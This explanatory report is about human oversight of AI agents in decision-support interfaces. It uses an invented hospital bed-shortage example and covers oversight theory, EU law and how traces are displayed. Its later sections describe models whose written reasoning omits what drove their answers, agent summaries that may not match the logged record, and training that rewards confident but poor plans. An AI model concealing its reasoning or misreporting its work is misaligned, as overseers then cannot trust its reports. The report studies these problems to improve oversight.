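# Human oversight of AI agents in decision-support interfaces: what users can see, correct and override

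## What a decision-support agent is and what overseeing it involves

Decision-support software helps a person make a decision, such as which supplier to use or where to cut a budget, but leaves the choice to them. Its familiar form is the dashboard, a screen of charts, tables and filters that a designer laid out in advance. Large language models have added another form, in which the user asks a question in ordinary words and an agent answers it. An agent is a language model that works towards a goal over several steps, using tools and choosing its next step based on the results. Human oversight of such an agent means that the person using it can find out what it did, change or reject the result, stop the agent, and form a fair idea of how often it goes wrong.

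The word "agent" has no consensus definition, as IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) acknowledges. The framework, guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, instead lists common features: some independent planning and action, over multiple steps, towards a goal the user has set. (This is the January version; Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the authority updated it on 20 May.) *Building effective agents*, by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, more sharply distinguishes agents, in which the model directs the sequence of steps itself, from workflows, in which programmers fix the sequence in code and the model fills in the steps. The distinction matters for oversight because a developer can inspect a fixed sequence before anyone uses it, while an agent's sequence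 does not exist until the agent has run.

An error in a fixed dashboard is the same for everyone who opens it. Somebody wrote the query behind each chart, and an analyst who checks that query once has checked it for all later users, whereas an agent may write a new query for every question. Mistakes by a chatbot that only answers questions affect nothing outside the text until a reader acts on them. *Toward Safe and Responsible AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) describes the difference between such chatbots and agents as one between generating text and carrying out tasks.

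Changing what the user sees falls between answering and acting, and is particular to decision support. *Proactive VA* (Zhao, Shu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that operates an existing dashboard with tools for reading data, selecting items and setting filters. On a sales dashboard, it set the profit ratio slider to the range from −100% to 0, and the whole screen changed to match. The filter suited the question, but a user who then checks the agent's conclusion against the charts is looking at data the agent has already narrowed.

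### One request, from question to proposed action

This report uses one invented example throughout. On a Thursday, the bed manager of a hospital with three adult wards asks an agent which wards will run short of beds on Saturday.

The agent starts with a plan to estimate how many patients each ward will have, count the beds and subtract. Her question did not give an hour, say whether a patient due to go home on Saturday morning frees a bed, or define what counts as a bed. The agent decides these points itself. Such decisions are assumptions, meaning choices the agent makes that affect the result and that the user did not specify. Real systems work in much the same way. Xu, Suresh and Tang (2026), in *Inside OpenAI’s in-house data agent*, describe a tool that OpenAI's employees use to question the company's own data. It asks for clarification when a request is vague and applies a default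 if no reply comes. For example, if a question about business growth gives no dates, the tool may use the last seven days or the last 30.

The agent then makes tool calls. A tool call is a single request from the agent to outside software, such as a request to query a database or send a message. The model only produces text, so it writes a structured block that names the tool and supplies the inputs, and the surrounding software runs the tool and returns the result. An interface can ask the user a question after the model writes the request and before the software runs the tool. In the example, the agent makes two calls, one to the admissions system for expected patients and one to the hospital's bed register.

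The intermediate results are 76 patients and 72 beds. The bed count is too high because the register lists every bed the hospital owns, including 5 closed for maintenance, and the agent never queried the separate table of closures. An OpenAI employee quoted by Xu and colleagues describes the same problem for analysts using the company's many near-identical tables: "Some include logged-out users, some don't." OpenAI's agent inspects its own intermediate results, and if a query returns no rows, it looks for the faulty join or filter and tries again. A check like that would not help the bed manager, because 72 is a plausible number of beds.

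The agent uses these figures to report a shortage of 4 beds, 3 in general medicine and 1 in surgery. It redraws the ward chart with those two wards at the top and orthopaedics marked as full but coping. Finally, it offers to send a neighbouring hospital requests to take 4 patients.

| Ward | Patients expected | Beds the agent counted | Closed beds among them | Shortage reported | True shortage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
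| General medicine | 31 | 28 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Surgery | 25 | 24 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Orthopaedics | 20 | 20 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 76 | 72 | 5 | 4 | 9 |

The true shortage is 9. If the manager sends the four requests and the other hospital accepts them, five patients will still have no bed on Saturday. The answer to her question is also wrong, because the list omits orthopaedics, which will run short. One bad count has affected the totals, the ranking, the chart and the number of requests. IMDA warns that the same can happen when several agents work in a chain, and gives the example of a false inventory figure that leads other agents to order too much or too little stock.

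The trace, as the term is used here, is the record of the agent's steps that the interface shows to the user. Developers use the word for a fuller record. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines a trace as the complete record of a run, including every output, tool call, piece of reasoning and intermediate result. The user may see only a summary, and a summary of this run could easily read "counted available beds", which is the step that failed.

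### Seeing, correcting and overriding

Could the manager find the closed beds? To do so she would have to get from the figure of 72 back to the register, and notice there that the list includes beds nobody can use. Xu and colleagues report that their agent summarises its assumptions and steps beside each answer and links to the underlying query results, which would give her a route. It is not a guaranteed one. An agent can list only the assumptions that the model has identified as assumptions, and the model may have treated "beds on the register" and "available beds" as the same thing without registering any choice between them. She might also catch the error from her own knowledge: if she walked past the closed orthopaedic bay that morning, a chart showing 20 usable beds there will look odd to her, with no trace at all. (How displays can help with this is a subject of its own.)

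Being able to find an error doesn't mean being able to correct it. Once she has found the five beds, she needs a way to exclude them and have everything recomputed, so that the total becomes 9, orthopaedics joins the list, the chart changes and the draft requests go from four to nine. An interface that let her edit only the headline figure would leave a correct number above a wrong chart and a wrong set of requests. Typing "leave out closed beds" into a chat box may do better, but if the agent then repeats the whole analysis, it may also change another choice, such as the hour of the day, which she would have to check as well. *MUSE* (2026), a research interface for data-science agents, instead lets the user select one problematic step and revise it in context. The OpenAI agent offers to save a correction for later use, either for one person or for everybody, so a correction can affect next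 Saturday's answer too, whether it was right or mistaken.

An override is a user's decision to reject, replace or reverse what the agent produced or did. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the official online text of the human-oversight provision in the EU's AI Act, uses the similar phrase "disregard, override or reverse the output". The manager can reject the transfer plan or replace it with nine requests that she writes herself. If the four have already gone out, she can try to recall them, but that may not undo their effects. IMDA lists sending communications among irreversible actions, together with making payments and permanently deleting data. A recall is a second message, and by the time it arrives the other hospital may have promised the beds or turned someone else away.

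A user can have one of these abilities without the others. A manager with a bad feeling about the plan can reject it without learning about the closed beds, which leaves her with neither a plan nor a correct figure. Or she can see the problem but have no way to correct it in the interface, and do the sums on paper.

If she instead accepts the figure of 4, that is overreliance, which means accepting a wrong output. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) extends the term to handing a decision to a system that should not have it. Following earlier work, the paper also distinguishes overreliance, which is something people do, from trust, which is an attitude. Saving time and reducing workload also affect reliance, so a manager who distrusts the agent may still press "send" at the end of a double shift. The opposite failure,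 underreliance, is rejecting a correct answer.

Automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over contrary evidence or one's own checking, is one explanation researchers offer for overreliance. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, an article on automated advice in hiring, quotes the definition by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, who divided the resulting errors into omissions and commissions. The manager would make an error of omission if she failed to look up closures because the agent had flagged no problem, and an error of commission if she accepted the 4 despite having the maintenance notice on her desk. Overreliance can also occur without this bias. If the interface gave her no way to discover the closed beds and nobody had told her about them, she accepted a wrong output because she lacked information, and advice to be more vigilant would have helped her little.

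### Two meanings of "evaluation results"

On such a screen, "evaluation results" can mean two different things. They can be the agent's assessment of the user's problem, such as the ranking of wards, the shortage of 4, or perhaps a comparison between transferring patients and postponing operations. They can also be the results of tests of the agent itself. Developers call such a test an "eval", which Anthropic defines as giving an AI system an input and applying grading logic to its output.

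Xu and colleagues give an example of this for a data agent. They collected questions about important metrics and, for each one, hand-wrote a "golden" query in SQL, a database language, that returns the right result. The test gives the agent the question, runs the query it writes, and compares both the query and the resulting data with the golden version. The wording need not match, because two differently written queries can be equally correct. A grading program then gives a score and an explanation. For agents that act, the grader has to check more than the final message. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent says that it has booked a flight, and the grader should check whether the reservation exists in the database. A bed agent that reports "requests sent" should be checked in the same way.

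Suppose the hospital's analysts had tested the bed agent on 200 old questions and it had answered 184 correctly, or 92%. (These numbers are invented too.) The manager would learn something about the agent's general accuracy, but not whether Saturday's answer is correct. If no test question involved closed beds, the score would not reflect that weakness. If the score were printed next to "shortage: 4 beds", she might misread it as a 92% chance that the shortage is 4. The same agent can also answer the same question differently on different runs. Anthropic calculates that an agent that succeeds at a task 75% of the time has a 0.75³, or about 42%, chance of succeeding three times in a row.

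### When the person steps in

Oversight can happen before each step, while the agent works, or after it has finished. IMDA's framework describes four levels of human involvement. At the highest level, the human directs and approves every step. At the lowest, the agent completes its task without approval, and someone may audit its actions later. At the two levels in between, the agent stops for permission at significant or critical steps. In the more collaborative of these two, the human can also pause the agent or take over at any time.

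Approving each step lets the manager veto an action before it happens. In the example, she would be asked to approve a query to the admissions system, then a query to the bed register, then four messages. The error enters at the register query. She could refuse that query, but she probably lacks the information to know she should, because she would have to notice that a line of database code is missing a condition about closures. The request to send the messages is in plain language, but the count they rely on was made several steps earlier.

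In monitoring with power to intervene, the agent runs while a person watches and steps in if something looks wrong. Users of OpenAI's data agent can interrupt an analysis midway and redirect it. *AdaLens* (2026) is a research interface for supervising long-running data analysis in this way. The analyst steers by manipulating parts of the analysis on the screen. Monitoring spares the manager a string of prompts, but it works only if she is watching when the count appears and reacts before the agent starts sending messages.

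Reviewing afterwards takes the least attention, but how much it protects patients depends on whether the agent can act before the review. If the agent can only read data, she can take her time examining the finished answer before she acts on it, and no patient has yet been affected. If it can send requests on its own, a review on Monday morning comes too late for the five people its requests left without a bed on Saturday. An organisation can therefore schedule oversight differently for different steps of one request, letting the queries run unattended while the transfer requests wait for her approval.

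## What effective oversight requires, in theory and in law

When the queries run but the transfer requests wait for the manager, the work is divided between a machine and a person. Engineers divided work in similar ways in chemical plants, power stations and cockpits decades before language models existed, and much of the theory of oversight comes from how this affected the operators.

### What automation leaves to people

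Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that a plant can become harder to operate after a computer takes over most of the work. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to operators, who usually have to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

Taking over a process requires skills that watching it does not exercise. Operators who no longer control a process by hand lose their fine sense of timing, and their knowledge of the process fades too, because people recall best what they use often. Yet they have to step in when something has gone wrong, which takes more skill than usual. They also need to know the current state of the process. Bainbridge notes that manual operators might come in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for what the plant was doing, which someone answering an alarm can't do. She also reports a concern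 that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand. A bed manager who has counted beds every morning for ten years may sense that 72 is too many, while a successor who has always asked the agent has less experience to judge by.

Watching is also difficult. Citing vigilance experiments, Bainbridge says that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. An alarm can monitor the source instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't ensure attention, since people can write down numbers without taking them in. If a company installed the computer because it decides better than the operator, the operator has no good basis for judging which of its decisions to accept, which Bainbridge calls "an impossible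 task".

Some of these points apply to decision support better than others. The half-hour limit concerns screens where almost nothing happens, so it matters less for a manager who asks three questions a day and reads each answer with fresh attention than for someone supervising an analysis that runs all afternoon. The manager's task is also not impossible in Bainbridge's sense, because the manager may have information the agent lacks, such as which bay has closed. Her position would be closer to the operator's if the agent ranked 4,000 patients by risk using a formula she could not work through herself.

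Bainbridge's remedies could still serve as design advice for agents. If a person must check the details of a computer's decisions, the computer should use methods and criteria that the person can follow, and work at a speed they can follow, even if that is technically less efficient. Automatic systems should fail obviously, unlike the bed agent, which failed quietly by giving a plausible number. Operators should control the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that is impossible. She also warns that a display designed for normal conditions can hide the beginnings of abnormal ones.

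The standard definition of the operator's "picture" of the plant came in 1995, when Mica Endsley, a human-factors researcher, defined situation awareness as having three levels. IEEE's *Situational Awareness* gives these as perceiving the elements of a situation, comprehending their meaning, and projecting their likely future. The bed manager perceives the figure of 72, but she can comprehend it, and then project a shortage of 9 on Saturday, only if she knows that it counts every bed the hospital owns. She went wrong at comprehension, and a larger or better-placed number would help only with perception. Endsley's *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (2023) revisits Bainbridge's paper, finds its warnings still pertinent, and adds new difficulties, including that people struggle to understand AI systems and that the systems' limits are opaque.

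In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) proposed that designers decide how much to automate separately for four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and doing it. Each function can have its own level of automation, from fully manual to fully automatic. For choosing and acting, the levels form a ten-point scale. Around the middle, the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and one level higher it gives the person a limited time to veto. At the top level, it acts without regard to the person.

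In these terms, the bed agent acquires and analyses information with a high level of automation but acts only with approval. The manager's approval therefore does not cover the stage where the error entered. The general statement that "a human approves significant steps" is true of this agent but does not show that gap.

### Four conditions on the person

The human-factors work explains how oversight fails. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, set out to define when it succeeds. They take its main purpose to be reducing risk, and propose that a person is effective in overseeing a system if and only if four conditions hold:

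- **Causal power:** the person can make a sufficient difference to the system or its effects.
- **Epistemic access:** the person knows enough about the situation, including the risk and what would reduce it.
- **Self-control:** the person can decide on any available course of action and follow it through.
- **Fitting intentions:** the person wants to do what the role requires.

Causal power excludes what the paper calls "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work or an objection that is ignored by default. For epistemic access, the manager needs to know that the count may include closed beds and that she can exclude them, but she doesn't need perfect knowledge or an understanding of how a language model works. She lacks self-control if she hasn't slept the night before, or if the work is so dull that a normal person's mind would wander. Her intentions are unfitting if, for example,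 her bonus depends on how few transfers she arranges.

Effectiveness comes in degrees, and the definition leaves open how much is enough for a given use. That limits its value as a test, since two auditors could apply it to the same hospital and disagree. It is more useful for finding out what is missing. The first three conditions are also, on the paper's account, those for moral responsibility. If the manager had no way of learning about the closures, she was not responsible for missing them, even if the log records her approval. (The paper warns against treating this as a legal definition.)

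Sterz and colleagues then list 16 factors that help or hinder oversight, and mark which conditions each one usually affects. Five concern technical design: options to intervene, adaptability, understandability, readable inputs and outputs, and preselection of the outputs to review. All five affect causal power or epistemic access, but none affects self-control or intentions. The factors that affect those two conditions, such as training, exhaustion, job design and conflicts of role, concern the person or the workplace. Some factors can both help and hinder. For example, people who feel accountable may pay closer attention, but they may also let doubtful outputs pass if every override requires a written report.

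One of the role conflicts is built into decision support. The bed manager both uses the agent to do her work and checks it, so time spent checking delays the work. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on co-design workshops, applies the four conditions to the design of such jobs. It suggests that work that is stimulating and gives people autonomy can help them stay attentive and make fitting intentions more likely, although designers may be unable to stop someone who means harm.

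*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats oversight as a problem of organisational design first and interface design second. Its two tests are whether the system's behaviour responds to human reasons ("tracking") and whether someone can trace that behaviour to a person who understood and could influence it ("tracing"). Its example of failing both is a ration shop in India that relied on Aadhaar, the national biometric identity system. The system did not respond to the constitutional commitment to food. When it denied someone a ration, no identifiable person bore effective responsibility, and a better screen at the counter would not have changed that.

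### Telling wrong results from right ones

A person who meets all four conditions still has to judge particular outputs. Markus Langer and co-authors (2024), cited on this point in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), treat this as a signal detection task in which the overseer has to identify inadequate behaviour and decide whether to override it. Signal detection theory separates two influences on such decisions. Sensitivity (d′) is how well the person distinguishes wrong results from correct ones. The decision criterion is how much evidence of a problem they need before they reject a result.

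Both follow from two rates. The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that a reviewer rejects, and the false refusal rate is the share of correct outputs that they reject. If z(x) converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, measured in standard deviations, then

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false refusal rate)

criterion = −½ × [z(catch rate) + z(false refusal rate)]

A negative criterion means a tendency to reject. In the following hypothetical example, the bed manager reviews 100 results, 10 of which are wrong.

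| Situation | Catch rate | False refusal rate | d′ | Criterion | Wrong results caught | Correct results refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary week | 80% | 20% | 1.7 | 0 | 8 of 10 | 18 of 90 |
| The week after a bad mistake | 90% | 34% | 1.7 | −0.4 | 9 of 10 | 31 of 90 |
| Closed beds listed beside each count | 90% | 10% | 2.6 | 0 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 90 |

After the mistake, she catches one more error but also refuses 13 more correct results, because she has become more suspicious without getting better at telling good results from bad. The list of closed beds gives her the same catch rate by making errors easier to recognise. A banner reading "AI can make mistakes" would probably have the same effect as the bad week, since it gives her a reason for doubt but no information about the result in front of her.

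Accuracy alone is a misleading way to compare these situations. With the list of closed beds, she decides correctly 90 times out of 100, but so would a manager who accepted everything without looking. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which uses language models as overseers, gives this as a reason for measuring sensitivity and criterion separately. It says an elaborate trace might lower a reviewer's sensitivity by making errors harder to catch, or shift the criterion by inviting doubt. A designer would respond differently to each effect. These results from model overseers may not hold for people, though.

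Many interfaces add their own warnings. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) models a person who receives an alarm from a classifier and sets one criterion for when it sounds and another for when it doesn't. Suppose one result in ten is wrong, and an automatic check flags 80% of the wrong results and 20% of the correct ones. A flagged result is then wrong about 31% of the time and an unflagged one about 3% of the time, so the manager can reasonably reject a flagged result on much less additional evidence. But she will be least suspicious of the errors the check missed, which could easily include the closed beds.

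The model simplifies a good deal by sorting results into right and wrong, since a transfer plan can be right about surgery and wrong about orthopaedics. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* also points out that someone monitoring an agent needs a signal that distinguishes a bad action from a merely unusual one. For example, postponing operations for the first time in a year may be a good solution, while an agent that repeats last week's transfers may be using last week's bed count.

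### A chain of probabilities

For oversight to stop an error, the interface has to make the error visible, the user has to notice it, judge it correctly and act in time, and the control has to work. A user who disagrees with a result but doesn't act has not stopped it. Each step depends on the ones before it, so the chance of success is found by multiplying the probabilities of each step, given that the earlier steps succeeded. The figures below are illustrative, not measurements.

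| Step | Chance, if the earlier steps succeeded | Errors remaining in the chain, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| The error is visible | 0.90 | 90 |
| The user notices it | 0.60 | 54 |
| The user judges it correctly | 0.80 | 43 |
| The user acts in time | 0.70 | 30 |
| The control works | 0.95 | 29 |

Three of the five steps succeed at least 80% of the time, yet about 71 in 100 errors get through. Raising the success rate of the "notices" step from 0.6 to 0.9 increases the share of errors stopped from 29% to 43%. Replacing the control with one that never fails increases it only to 30%, because most errors get through before anyone uses the control. A faultless stop button is easy to specify and demonstrate, but a team that spends its budget on one will gain very little if users seldom see a reason to press it.

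The steps can also affect one another. Suppose the designers print every query and every row it returned. All errors are now visible, but the manager has so much to read that her chance of noticing one falls to 0.5. The share of errors stopped becomes 1.0 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.95, or about 27%, which is lower than before. For the same reason, multiplying a "noticing" rate from one experiment by a "judging" rate from another does not give a reliable forecast. The judging rate has to come from people who noticed the problem under the conditions in which the noticing rate was measured.

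Each of the three theories in this section explains part of this chain. The user needs Endsley's perception and comprehension to notice and judge an error. Self-control and fitting intentions affect whether she keeps looking and whether she acts, and she has causal power if the control works. However, the chain counts only errors stopped, so a manager who rejected everything would score well. The false refusal rate has to accompany it.

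### When an interruption pays

An approval prompt tries to improve the chain by forcing the user to look at a particular moment. It costs her time, so a designer needs some rule for when to use one. The simplest is to ask when

p × d × L > c

where p is the chance that the proposed action is wrong, d the catch rate at the prompt (a different quantity from d′), L the loss if a wrong action goes ahead, and c the cost of asking. The left-hand side is the loss that an average prompt prevents.

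For example, if an action has a 2% chance of being wrong (p = 0.02) and a wrong action loses $500 (L = $500), errors cost $10 per action on average. If a prompt costs $1.50 of the user's time, it is worth showing only if the user would catch more than 15% of the wrong actions. At a catch rate of 30%, each prompt prevents $3.00 of loss on average. At 10%, it prevents $1.00, 50 cents less than it costs, and the organisation would do better to let the action run without a prompt or to prohibit it. Experiments have measured how often people catch unsafe actions at such prompts, and designers should check those figures before assuming a catch rate near 100%.

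The rule omits several things, and false refusals are the easiest to add. If the user refuses a share f of correct actions and each refusal costs M, asking pays only when

p × d × L > c + (1 − p) × f × M

If f = 0.05 and M = $20, false refusals add $0.98 to the cost of each prompt and raise the required catch rate from 15% to about 25%.

Each prompt can also reduce the attention that later ones receive. Suppose an extra prompt in the morning lowers the catch rate at each of the next 20 by one percentage point. On the figures above, that loses 20 × 0.01 × $10, or $2.00. At a catch rate of 30%, the extra prompt gains $1.50 after its own cost, so adding it leaves a net loss of 50 cents for the day. A designer who tests each prompt separately could therefore approve too many.

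Other omissions make prompts look less useful than they are. An average loss of $500 may hide a small chance of a catastrophe, which an organisation may sensibly pay more than $1.50 to avoid. The harm can also fall on people whose losses the calculation leaves out, like the patients in the hospital example. Even when the user approves the action, a prompt may tell her something she needs for her next decision. In practice, p is the hardest number to obtain because it varies from one action to another. Nothing in the bed agent's data suggested a mistake, so it would have had no reason to assign a high p to its transfer requests.

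### Do agents wear down the people who oversee them?

In the calculations so far, the designer can measure the user's abilities and then rely on them. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that working with agents erodes those abilities. They begin with why a person has to assess an agent's conduct while it works. Agents can take harmful or irreversible actions, nobody can list and test every sequence of steps in advance, and reviewing the output afterwards misses some errors.

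That person is usually also the user, who must approve actions, check results and foresee consequences while trying to finish a task. The agent produces material faster than anyone can review it, and users who face repeated prompts stop paying close attention to what they approve. Because the agent does the work, users also lose the practice that would maintain their expertise. The paper's claim that "oversight degrades the overseer" restates Bainbridge's irony.

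Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop that Bainbridge's control rooms did not have. Developers train and evaluate models partly on how people respond to them. If tired users approve fluent but poor plans, and a developer counts those approvals as successes, training can favour confident summaries that are easy to skim. Users then scrutinise the plans even less, and the quality of their approvals falls further. The loop depends on developers using approvals in this way without independently checking whether the approved actions were right.

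The proposed remedies fall into six groups. Strategic friction makes users think before they see or accept a result. For example, the manager might write down her own estimate of the shortage before the agent shows its figure. Decision design reserves people's attention for choices that need judgement. It sets limits within which the agent may act alone and presents related actions for review as a batch. Behavioural monitoring looks for signs that review has become a formality, such as approvals that get quicker while the plans get more complex. The other three groups, training, scheduling and role design, are up to the organisation that deploys the agent. They include regular practice without AI, enforced breaks, and removing targets that reward volume.

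The paper acknowledges that some of these have drawbacks. Monitoring how long staff take over approvals is workplace surveillance, and employees who know about it may wait ten seconds before clicking. Users may dislike systems designed to reduce their overreliance. The paper also suggests planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the user catches them. Bainbridge thought it was a mistake to artificially raise a computer's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting it. In a hospital, someone might also act on the planted error, so a test on last month's questions would be safer than one on Saturday's.

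The most serious objection that Mitchell and colleagues answer is that the effects are modest and people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent proposes actions across a plan that is already running. They also cite users' reports of failing attention and a brain-activity study of people writing essays with language models, and say that agents are improving faster than people can adjust. The difference from search engines is real for agents that act, but much smaller for a decision-support agent that only answers questions. The self-reports and brain recordings also don't show whether an experienced manager catches fewer wrong bed counts after a year with an agent. Finding out would require measuring the same people repeatedly, with and without the tool.

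The paper prescribes different remedies for fatigue and loss of expertise, and a hospital would need both. Fatigue sets in over a shift, and breaks or a change of task may relieve it. Expertise fades much more slowly, and a rested person can still lack it, so the paper also prescribes regular practice without AI. If a hospital introduced breaks but no practice, its managers could be alert but no longer know how to count beds.

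### Oversight as a way to excuse a poor system

A requirement for human oversight can do harm even when nobody's abilities decline. Ben Green argued in 2022 that such requirements may legitimise flawed systems. According to Sterz and colleagues, Green examined 41 policy documents from around the world and found repeated calls to limit fully automated decisions and preserve human discretion. He objected that there was little evidence that people can provide the oversight these policies expect of them. He wanted institutions to show that people can oversee a given system before relying on them to do so.

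If a supplier's bed agent makes too many errors and somebody objects, the supplier can use the excuse that a manager approves every transfer. On the illustrative figures in the probability chain, she stops 29% of errors. The other 71% go ahead with her name on the approval, and the hospital may then blame her for a fault in the product.

Sterz and colleagues accept that the evidence is mixed but do not give up on oversight. They cite cases in which operators identified errors by automated systems, and research on what helps operators do so. The two positions are compatible in practice. Meeting Green's demand for evidence means measuring how often operators catch errors, and the four conditions suggest where to look for the cause if that rate is low.

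### What the law asks for

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers, the companies that develop AI systems, to design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The Act defines "high-risk" by what a system is used for, so a tool that forecasts bed numbers may not qualify. If it doesn't, Article 14 is still a useful yardstick for the hospital, but not a legal duty. The article's fourth paragraph lists what the people overseeing a system must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate to the circumstances".

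| Article 14(4) | The person must be able to | What an interface can supply | What it cannot supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance | Test results, known weaknesses, a readable trace, alerts | Knowledge of the work; time to monitor |
| (b) | Remain aware of automation bias | Reminders; asking for the user's own view first | Rest, training, freedom from pressure to agree |
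| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | Definitions, assumptions, links to source data | Expertise in the subject |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Buttons to reject, edit and undo | Permission to disagree; another way of doing the work |
| (e) | Intervene, or halt the system in a safe state | A stop control that reaches the running action | Someone available to use it |

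Sterz and colleagues find the list uneven. Item (e) is specific enough to mention a "stop" button, while (a) leaves much to interpretation. Item (b) names one psychological bias but omits exhaustion and motivation. They also note that the list covers understanding the system's output but doesn't mention its input. The bed manager's problem was in the input, the register. A provider might cover such a problem under "limits" in item (a), but could also satisfy (c) with a clear explanation of the number 72 that left out closures.

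Article 26(2) requires deployers, the organisations that use the system, to give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This covers much of the table's last column. Neither article directly requires fitting intentions, since the law addresses conduct. However, penalties elsewhere in the Act give organisations a reason to care about such intentions.

High-risk systems do not have to meet these duties yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a July 2026 article in The National Law Review, reports that an amending law has postponed the duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that existing EU safety law covers. Technical standards should eventually make the duties more specific, and providers that follow those standards will be presumed to comply. As Sterz and colleagues point out, a court could still find that a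 particular design was not "effective", and it would then have to define the word.

American law on software for clinicians is narrower. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. One condition, which the Food and Drug Administration applies, is that a health professional can independently review the basis for the software's recommendations, so that the professional need not rely primarily on them. To meet this condition, an agent that recommended discharging a particular patient would need to show the doctor which findings and reasoning led to the recommendation. In terms of the chain, the condition mainly concerns whether an error is visible, and a product can make review possible even if the doctor never has time to do it.

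Time is also the resource a hospital can most easily leave out of its plans. Suppose the bed manager receives 30 answers in a shift and needs four minutes to trace each one to its sources, or two hours in total. If her rota allows 20 minutes for this, she can trace five and must either trust the other 25 or leave them unused.

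## How interfaces show what the agent did

The time the bed manager needs to trace an answer depends on what she can open on the screen. A decision-support interface can offer up to seven more layers beneath the answer. Software produces some of these layers and the model writes others, which affects how much she can rely on each.

| Layer | Where it comes from | Error it can reveal | Would it reveal the 5 closed beds? |
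|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | The model writes it | An implausible conclusion | Only to someone who already knows the wards |
| Plan | The model writes it before starting | A missing or misguided step | No: "count the beds" sounds right |
| Trace | Software logs the steps; a model may summarise them | A source the agent never consulted | Yes, if the reader knows about the closures table and notices that no call went to it |
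| Query or code | The model writes it and software runs it | A missing condition or a faulty join | Yes, to someone who reads SQL and knows where the hospital records closures |
| Source passages or rows | Software or a model selects them from the data | A claim that its source doesn't support | No: all 72 rows describe real beds |
| Assumptions | The model lists them | A definition the user would not have chosen | Yes, if the list includes "every bed on the register is usable" |
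| Intermediate tables | Software returns them | A wrong subtotal, or missing rows | Perhaps: orthopaedics has 20 beds where its staff would expect 17 |
| Change to the display | Software applies what the agent requested | A misleading filter, order or axis | No: the chart correctly shows a wrong count |

The error with the closed beds is hard to find because the agent left out a step. The trace shows a call to the bed register but no call to the closures table. The query might read `SELECT ward, COUNT(*) FROM beds GROUP BY ward`, which is valid code but counts every bed the hospital owns. An interface could make such omissions easier to see by listing the related tables the agent didn't use beside those it did. The assumption line is the quickest to read and requires no knowledge of SQL, but the model may not include it.

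### Recorded events and the agent's own account

A logged tool call with its output is good evidence that the call happened and returned that output, but logged reasoning is evidence only that the model wrote it. *MUSE*, the research interface for data-science agents, records both among its five kinds of event: the agent's reasoning, its tool calls with their inputs and outputs, its code, signals such as errors, and intermediate results such as dataset summaries.

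Some log entries look like records of what the agent did but are only the agent's claims. MUSE divides its log into stages wherever the agent marks a step as complete, so the user has to look at the cleaned data to confirm an entry such as "Data cleaning complete". MUSE shows each stage at five levels of detail. A language model writes the title, summary and lists of sub-steps, which puts them even further from the record. The fifth level shows the code and tool outputs themselves.

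Sample code from Microsoft shows how an agent's account of what it did can differ from the record. The agent first produces structured data, which the software sends to the screen, and then a second model run writes a user-friendly summary. Nothing in that sequence ensures that the summary matches the data. If the first output isn't valid structured data, the code stops without sending anything new to the screen.

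A tick beside a tool call can mislead users if it appears before the tool has run. AG-UI, an open protocol that connects agents to the applications people use, reports a tool call with one event for its start, one or more for its inputs, and one for its end. The "end" event means that the request is complete. The application may run the tool only after that, and the outcome arrives in a separate result event. If the bed agent's interface showed "transfer request sent" at the end event, the hospital's software might not yet have sent the request.

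### What displayed reasoning can tell the reader

Many interfaces also show the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. The displayed reasoning may be incomplete. For example, the AG-UI protocol includes an event for encrypted reasoning, which the application stores and returns to the model's provider without reading it. Even reasoning shown in full may leave out the factors that determined the answer.

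In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what changed their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one answer. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Newer models have replaced both, and a planted hint in a quiz is unlike a query to a bed register, so these rates are weak evidence of how often a current data agent omits something. But they show that a coherent explanation can omit the deciding factor.

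If the agent's reasoning mentions that the register may include closed beds, the bed manager can check this in a minute, but if it doesn't mention closures, she has learned nothing about whether the count is right.

### Finding the text behind an answer

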